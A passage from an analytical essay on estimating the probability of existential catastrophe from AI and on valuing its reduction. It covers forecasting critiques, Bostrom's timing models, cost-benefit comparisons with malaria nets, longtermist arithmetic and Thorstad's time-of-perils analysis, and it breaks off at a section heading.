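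The most original argument is that track records are a poor test of whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks. One forecaster might always give the true probability of an event, while a second does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. For a danger with a true probability of one in a million, the second forecast is ten thousand times too high. But if the probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent, only one event in a hundred falls below 1 per cent, and on those the two forecasters get nearly the same score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score. With logarithmic scoring, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

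The same formula implies that, even with logarithmic scoring, it would take roughly ten thousand forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 10 per cent. Most people will never make nearly that many, so a good record on everyday questions can't rule out that a forecaster's 10 per cent for AI should be 1 per cent.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who goes into AI research and forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of her range. This last argument is weaker than it looks because, as they say in a footnote, the best policy under such a rule is to report the mean of the range, which is also the right figure for a cost-benefit analysis.

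Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is reasonable in a debate about banning open AI models, where a company may lose its business over a danger it doesn't believe in, but leaving out those reasons is a poor way to find the most accurate estimate. They don't object to companies and private individuals using forecasts, so the political half of their argument doesn't apply to a donor or to someone choosing a career.

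A government's decisions imply an estimate of the risk even if it refuses to name one. Suppose it counts a catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, about a year of world output, and could spend $10 billion on a programme that would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worth the money if the risk is above 0.1 per cent. If the government rejects it as too expensive, it acts as though the risk is lower than that. But this doesn't give the government a reason to believe any particular figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor want a reason that officials could explain to the people who bear the cost.

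Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the numbers don't aid clear thinking anyway. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves that. But the example supports the use of numbers at least as well, because if Khan had only called the risk "low", nobody would have found out how differently she and they understood the word. Her figure still leaves unclear what she meant by "doom".

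They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and forecasts of things people can check, such as scores on good tests and effects on jobs. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think these would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies shouldn't also have to make sense if the risk is high. That seems a fair objection. Checkable forecasts don't easily resolve the disagreement either, since the first results from the 2022 tournament showed no link between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

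### Exaggerated risks

Thorstad makes a narrower criticism, that Ord exaggerated the danger from climate change and engineered pandemics. The estimates in Aird's spreadsheet offer some support on pandemics. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent over a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, estimated 0.00019 per cent a year, or about 0.02 per cent a century. Pamlin and Armstrong gave 0.0001 per cent for synthetic biology.

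People who prefer Ord's figure can reply, as the tournament's teams did, that new technology will make attacks easier. They are probably right. But the same reply could be used to dismiss any reassuring evidence from the past, so anyone who relies on it should say what would persuade them to lower their estimate.

Exaggerating every risk by the same factor does not change their ranking. If all of Ord's figures were divided by ten, AI would still come first, although fewer expensive policies would be worth their cost. The order could change if he exaggerated some risks more than others. AI would lose first place to engineered pandemics if he had inflated its figure more than three times as much as theirs, and it would fall level with nuclear war if he had inflated its figure a hundred times as much as the one for nuclear war.

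### How the methods score

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards, along with the methods used to produce them. They scored each method on four criteria: rigour (whether it makes good use of the limited evidence), uncertainty (whether it measures doubt and corrects for bias), accessibility (whether a small research group could use it) and utility (whether the results help people set priorities). They call the scores informal. The table shows eight of their ten methods.

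| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting forecasters by track record | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Base rates and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
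| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

No method scores best on every criterion. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. The highest-scoring method adapts an existing large scientific model, such as a climate model, and no such model exists for AI. Base rates scored low, which may surprise readers who think of history as the objective option. In one dispute about whether influenza research could start a pandemic, two sets of researchers used the same simple model but got answers more than ten million times apart because they put different figures into it.

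The low score for track records predates the 2022 tournament and reflects how hard it is to test anyone's skill at forecasting unprecedented events. Beard and colleagues also note that superforecasters became noticeably less accurate about events more than a year ahead, and wanted AI researchers to make more use of structured discussion. The tournament and the MIT Delphi study have since included it.

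Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He noted that the methods with the best results are generally the hardest to use, so quick estimates are usually poor. He also questioned whether analysts always need a number, since an action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He added that decision-makers are often less interested in the final figure than in what the analysis taught them about the danger.

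Beard and colleagues replied to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020). They accept the trade-off but think the field could easily improve on both counts. In their original review, for example, they say that most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty with a few hours of training, and that writing down one's reasoning takes almost no effort. They suspect that researchers avoid doing so because openly stated doubts and reasons are easier to attack. They also say that the accuracy needed depends on how an estimate will be used. An insurer needs an accurate probability, while an official setting priorities may only need to know which of two catastrophes is more likely.

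### Giving a range instead of a point

Someone who finds any single figure too precise can give a range instead, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Given a ticket that pays £100 if some event happens, a person might be willing to buy it for £1 or less and sell it for £10 or more, but refuse to trade at prices in between. On a betting interpretation, her probability for the event is then 1 to 10 per cent. This is vaguer than a distribution because she doesn't weight the values inside the range, so the range has no mean.

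A range can also show how much the evidence leaves open. In an example from Beard and colleagues, someone thinks humanity's ability to adapt supports a 30 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and a 10 per cent chance of not surviving. The other 60 per cent is assigned to neither outcome, so on that evidence alone the chance of extinction could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent.

Some decisions are easy even though the estimates for AI range from 0.1 to 50 per cent. If a catastrophe again counts as a loss of $100 trillion, removing a tenth of the risk is worth $10 billion at the bottom of the range and $5 trillion at the top. A policy that does so for less than $10 billion is therefore worth its cost at every figure in the range, and one that costs more than $5 trillion is worth it at none. For policies that cost between those amounts, the answer depends on the true risk.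 A $1 trillion policy is worth its cost if the risk is 13.2 per cent, the arithmetic mean of the five estimates, but not at the median or the geometric mean of odds.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but the range of estimates doesn't determine which rule to adopt. A cautious government could plan for the worst figure in the range, which would favour the trillion-dollar policy, but then one person who says 50 per cent can justify almost any expense. It could instead require a policy to pass at every figure, but then one person who says 0.1 per cent can block almost any policy. Or it could choose the option it would regret least if it turned out to be wrong. This rule also favours acting, because acting wastes about $990 billion if the risk is 0.1 per cent, while doing nothing gives up a net benefit of $4 trillion if the risk is 50 per cent.

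All of these calculations assume that the policy works. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a restriction on AI could increase the danger. If so, the higher the estimated risk, the more harm a mistaken restriction could do, and the government needs to know more about the policy before it worries about the range of estimates.

A wide range of estimates can be enough to rank a risk. Even an estimate of 0.1 per cent for AI is ten times Ord's figure for all natural disasters other than pandemics, so AI ranks above them across the whole range. At the low end, however, AI ranks below nuclear war, which the tournament's nuclear specialists gave a 0.55 per cent chance of causing extinction.

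### Testing an estimate

These checks take an hour or two and will catch many of the bad numbers in circulation.

1. **Find the original.** Christiano called his 10 per cent in Aird's spreadsheet "kind of a random number", and Fodor wrote that his own estimates shouldn't be taken very seriously. Fodor also appears at 0.05 per cent in Aird's list but at 0.0005 per cent in Hadshar's, so at least one of them may have misreported him or recorded a different event.
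2. **Ask what would change it.** A forecaster should be able to name something that would make her double her estimate and something that would make her halve it. If she can't, the number mostly expresses her general attitude to AI.
3. **Count sources instead of people.** Find out who had seen whose estimate first. CSER, the Cambridge centre where Beard and colleagues' collection of estimates began, advises against combining figures without checking how they might interact.
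4. **Ask the same question another way.** Try odds instead of percentages, the chance of survival instead of catastrophe, or three steps instead of six. If the answer changes tenfold, the range should be at least that wide.
5. **Separate the probability from the confidence.** The UN's climate panel uses one set of words for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is. "About 5 per cent, with low confidence" tells a funder that she should expect the figure to move.
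6. **See whether the decision depends on it.** Work out the probability at which the choice would change, then compare it with the range. If the whole range is on one side, a better estimate wouldn't change the decision.

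## Valuing a reduction in risk for people alive today

A funder with an estimate of the risk still has to decide what reducing it is worth. The least controversial way is to count only people alive today. The expected number of lives saved is then the reduction in the probability of extinction multiplied by the world's population.

Suppose $10 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the money would save 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. It will almost certainly save no one, because the expected figure comes entirely from the 1 in 10,000 chance that it prevents extinction.

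### Comparing AI safety with malaria nets

GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* estimates that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets in 2022–2024 saved one life for every $5,500, or roughly 900 nets at about $6 each. Its estimate for vitamin A supplements is $3,500 per life. The table shows how much $10 billion would have to reduce extinction risk to match these charities' cost per life saved.

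| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 82,000 | $122,000 |
| 0.01 | 820,000 | $12,200 |
| 0.022 | 1.8 million | $5,500 (same as nets) |
| 0.035 | 2.9 million | $3,500 (same as vitamin A) |
| 0.1 | 8.2 million | $1,220 |

In the invented example, the nets come out ahead by a factor of about two, but nobody knows the size of the reduction in AI risk to within a factor of two, or even ten. Many good studies have measured the effects of nets, whereas a funder of AI safety has to guess the risk, the share of it that research could remove, and how much of that her own money would add. If each guess is three times too high, the answer is 27 times too high. The effect could even be negative, for instance if the research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. GiveWell (2017) warns that even its own estimates have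 many limitations, and it also gives significant weight to an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence.

The comparison also depends on what counts as saving a life. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who might have 60 years ahead of them, while the average person alive today has about 40. If the funder counts years instead of lives, the reduction needed to match the nets rises from 0.022 to 0.033 percentage points. A catastrophe several decades away would also kill fewer of the people alive now, because many will have died of something else by then. Permanent disempowerment that left everyone alive would not count, although most people would pay a good deal to avoid it.

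### What governments pay to save a life

Rich countries spend far more than $5,500 to save one of their own citizens. Their economists use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would accept $10 million to die. American agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

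Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their threshold for a global catastrophe is 5 billion deaths, much higher than the usual tenth of humanity. The calculation has four steps:

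1. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives over a decade, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

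The package is therefore worth more than it costs even on these cautious assumptions. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years are worth $517 billion. With the figures Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a vast number of worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it is if the risk is as high as they think. Working mainly from Ord's estimates, they put the risk at about 1.85 per cent per decade, so the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of it. If the true risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove more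 than half.

The result is also mostly about pandemics. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised spending goes to biological threats, and at most $10 billion goes to AI. The biological spending can be justified without guessing about unprecedented disasters, because COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and pandemics that bad seem to come about once a century. There is no such record for AI. To pay for itself at the same prices, the AI spending would have to cut the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. This is a fourteenth of the reduction needed to save as many lives per dollar as the nets, so a programme could easily pass the government's test and still save fewer lives per dollar than GiveWell's charities.

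Shulman and Thornley count only the benefits to people alive today because an argument from future generations could justify crushing sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they think no democratic government could sustain such a policy. They believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as that policy would. But it offers little support for some projects, such as refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild civilisation, because these do little for most people alive today. They think governments should fund refuges only as much as voters, out of concern for the future, are willing to pay for.

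### What share of national income to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how much a country should spend on the risk from AI if its people care only about themselves. Jones starts with COVID-19. Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit the disease, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

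For his main estimate, Jones assumes that there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in his model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. When he varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those with a very low risk or very ineffective spending.

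The 15.8 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with his own value of life. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations in his March 2025 draft seem to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If that is right, the simulations have the same problem, and the best amount to spend under his main assumptions would be zero.

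However, Jones makes the very pessimistic assumption that spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. At the rate in the $10 billion example, the same reduction would cost $250 billion, about a hundred times less, and would be worth to Americans alone more than 30 times what it cost. The case for a large programme therefore depends much more on how effective the first few billion dollars are than on the value of a life. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

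### The benefits people would miss

The AI systems that might kill everyone might also make people much richer and cure their diseases, whereas an asteroid impact offers no such benefits. Spending money on safety research need not delay these benefits, but stopping or slowing AI probably would, and some people alive today would die before receiving them.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how large a risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on γ (gamma), a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never pass a ceiling. People with a higher γ are more risk-averse because they have less to gain from a gamble that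 might make them rich.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ about 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth adds little to the value of a year of life, because extra consumption matters less the more people already have. In a later set of slides, Jones (2025) gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs. On Jones's scale, a year of life at the present American standard is worth 6, a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7, and death is worth 0. Gambling a certain 6 for a chance of 7 therefore makes sense only if the risk of death is below one in seven. Ordinary growth would bring half of the gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit falls to one in fourteen,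 or 7.1 per cent.

This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Because Jones discounts the future, this raises the value of a life by only about a third, but that is enough to justify a risk of up to 25 per cent. Longer life therefore matters far more than greater wealth, at least for people who are already comfortable. Someone very poor would gain more from growth and could reasonably accept a higher risk for it.

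Jones doesn't offer these figures as advice on whether to stop AI. His model counts people born later as well as those alive now, and it leaves out the option of pausing while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in a follow-up also called *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a programming error in that work, and with the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

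### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone was above 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

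In both cases the highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the value of life without AI to its value with AI. A future twice as good justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent, and one that is a tenth better justifies up to 9 per cent. The 97 per cent comes from treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40 years. Bostrom accepts that most people don't value their lives in proportion to their length, since few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

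He then adds the option of waiting. The table shows the best delay if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that the second row replaces equal weighting with discounting.

| Assumption | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
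| Later years count for less (3% a year) | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AI is also twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra life also has diminishing value | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

If people have 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year that the launch is delayed. When the launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year of research lowers that risk by 5 percentage points, so waiting is well worth it. On the assumptions in the first row, waiting stops being worth it once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. People would then launch, because waiting longer would lead to more deaths on average than the extra research would prevent.

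Bostrom allows only mildly for risk aversion, based on health economics studies that presumably asked about ordinary lifespans. Without discounting, a life of 1,400 years would still be worth about 14 times one of 40 years, and the limit on acceptable risk in his simplest model would fall only from 97 to 93 per cent. He also considers the view that extra years add little value to a life after about age 70. This would justify a much longer wait, since the young would risk losing a normal lifespan and the old would have little to gain. He rejects this view, partly because more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would have given up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

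The assumption about medicine is at least as important. A superintelligence might be safe but take decades to slow ageing, or its owners might not share the treatments. Ordinary research might also slow ageing without superintelligence, and people would then lose much less by waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become safer.

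Even on his assumptions, the best date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor would gain from an earlier launch, while the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. But not everyone's opinion follows their personal interest. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. He mentions his own chance of reaching 65 before AI kills him.

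A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, yet people will quote it as a reason to go faster. Bostrom answered that he doesn't regard the interests of existing people as the whole of ethics, and that it helps to study one part at a time. That is a fair defence of the method. But as came up in the discussion, existing people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, so counting only their own years of life leaves out some of what they care about.

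In many of the cases he models, Bostrom favors moving quickly until developers can build such a system, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause, because researchers will have the real system to study. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For instance, work might move to secret or military laboratories, or computing power might build up and make progress dangerously fast once it resumed.

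The people who decide when to launch AGI may not choose the date that is best for everyone. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an earlier analysis, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors in its model should accept even more risk. Safer techniques might then not reduce the total risk, because such actors could respond by launching sooner.

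Jones points out that his results also depend on treating a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. In a world of 8.2 billion people, both mean 820 million expected deaths. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that giving weight to this feeling could lower the risk worth taking.

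## Valuing a reduction in risk when future generations count

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. At today's population, the second war would kill 82 million more people than the first, which makes it about 1 per cent worse by number of deaths. Parfit thought it many times worse, because the survivors of the first war could have descendants for a very long time, and the second war would prevent all of those lives.

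Longtermists build on this thought to decide what people should do now. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The future could hold vastly more people than are alive today.
2. Their lives matter as much as ours.
3. We can do things now that make it less likely that humanity loses that future.
4. Even a small reduction in existential risk therefore does more good than almost anything else.

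### How many people there could be

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use three estimates of the number of future people. The most cautious assumes that 10 billion people live in each century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. That gives 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future people, or about 12,000 for every person now alive. The other two estimates, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴, allow for small chances that people settle space or that conscious digital beings exist.

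All three estimates are means, so a few possible futures with enormous populations can dominate them. Adding a 50 per cent chance of immediate human extinction to the cautious estimate only halves the expected number of people. Adding instead a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises it a hundredfold.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered a much larger future. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could use each one to power 10⁴² calculations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Together, those stars could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer if only biological humans count.

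Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is no worse than adding one percentage point to the risk of losing it all. A utilitarian who counts future people should therefore almost always choose safety over speed. (Someone who counts only people alive today has to balance the two, as Bostrom's later work on timing does.) His 2013 paper argued that even if a huge digital future had only a 1 per cent chance of being possible, removing a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point of existential risk would be worth more than saving a billion lives.

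The second premise rules out discounting well-being merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the argument would fail. Greaves and MacAskill say that moral philosophers almost all reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists, 38 per cent rejected it.

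### What $100 of AI safety work achieves

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, a view about the most important decisions people now face, such as where to give money or which career to choose. On this view, the best options are the ones that are best for the far future (everything after the next century or so), and most of the good they do will come then.

Their calculation for AI uses two inputs besides the number of future people. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent over the coming century, deliberately below the 1 to 10 per cent they found in expert opinion. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of those catastrophes. That would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, which works out at one in a trillion for each $100 spent. The table compares this with their figures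 for other spending.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10¹⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Health systems, to prevent pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Malaria nets, counting only near-term benefits | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the cautious estimate, $100 spent on AI safety would save 4,000 times as many lives as $100 spent on bed nets. If we counted only the 8.2 billion people alive today, it would save 0.008 lives, a third as many as bed nets.

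On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a dollar spent on AI safety also saves 5,000 times as many lives as a dollar spent on preventing pandemics, but this is much weaker evidence for a ranking. They assume that the AI risk is about 22 times the pandemic risk. The rest of the gap comes from their assumption that removing 1 per cent of the risk costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. The pandemic figure is at the top of the range of costs for a broad programme to improve health care, and they admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure. If AI safety were just as expensive, $100 spent on it would save 0.4 lives on the cautious estimate. That is still 16 times as many as $100 spent on nets, but most of the gap between AI and pandemics would disappear.

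The essay *against longtermism*, which responds to an earlier draft, objects that anyone who fiddles with the numbers can use this reasoning to cut off funding for any charity. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection. They calculate that nets would save more lives per dollar than AI safety if there were only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that chance. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they admit that others disagree.

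Their conclusion also applies only to the next money spent, since they aren't sure it would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on these problems. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise think the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism, and they are undecided about whether a more expansive form is correct.

### If the risk never falls

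The calculation treats the number of future people as separate from the level of risk. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this is a mistake for anyone who thinks the danger will last. He starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

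*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − *r*, so everything after the first term is just the whole series multiplied by 1 − *r*. That gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)*V*, and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

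If someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century's value plus the expected value of later centuries, or *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, which equals *fv* because *r* cancels.

Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more percentage points, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and these effects cancel out. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point gains a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20 per cent and half a century if it is 2 per cent.

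This greatly changes the calculation for AI. Suppose the total risk is 20 per cent in every century, and each century contains 10 billion lives. Surviving this century is then worth 50 billion lives, so spending $1 billion to cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is twice as cost-effective as the nets, compared with 4,000 times in the earlier calculation. A future of 100 trillion people would require a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century.

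Thorstad considers two ways the astronomical figures might still hold. First, later centuries might be more valuable because more people will live in them. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains half a century's value at a constant risk of 20 per cent, and 50 centuries' value at 0.2 per cent. Growth therefore raises the estimate much more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. Second, an action might lower the risk in every future century by a tenth. At a risk of 20 per cent, even that gains only five-ninths of a century's value.

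### The time of perils

The most promising defence of a high value for reducing risk is the time-of-perils hypothesis, which says that the risk is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. If this is right, getting humanity through the dangerous period secures an enormous future. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like ours, when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent per century.

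| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the risk never fell, the figure would be 0.1. The hypothesis restores a very high value only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

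Thorstad doubts all three of the main arguments for the hypothesis. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to manage its technology. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom could reduce the risk so steeply. If all countries united under one government, for instance, it would care about everyone on Earth, but some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so for them existential risk would become at most 20 times as important as it is now.

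Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his economic model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while people who fear AI and engineered viruses think the source is new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but governments have a strong incentive to leave a global problem to one another.

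Settling other planets would probably protect us less than some writers think. It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural causes this century at about 1 in 10,000, a tiny part of the 1 in 6 he estimates for total existential risk. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had conquered Earth, and colonies in distant star systems are many millennia away.

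Thorstad mentions a fourth argument, that advanced AI would itself end the perils, but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. A superintelligence that people could trust might govern the whole world, prevent wars and stop anyone from making a deadly virus. That would be a large enough change to end the perils, since it could remove several dangers at once and within decades. But the AI would have to stay trustworthy for thousands of years, and perhaps nobody could correct it if it changed. If many AI systems shared power instead, they might fight one another or invent new weapons faster than anyone could defend against them. The argument therefore depends on a benign version of the AI takeover that people who worry about AI want to prevent.

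However, the hypothesis can matter even to someone who thinks it unlikely. Suppose a funder sees a 10 per cent chance that the perils last two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, and a 90 per cent chance that risk stays at 20 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries on average, almost all of it from the less likely case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly certain either way about whether humanity will survive for a billion years. Thorstad's result is therefore strongest against people who think high risk alone is enough to justify longtermism. They also need a reason to think the chance of a safe future is more than negligible, and the value of reducing risk is roughly proportional to that chance.

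### Whether it matters that future people exist

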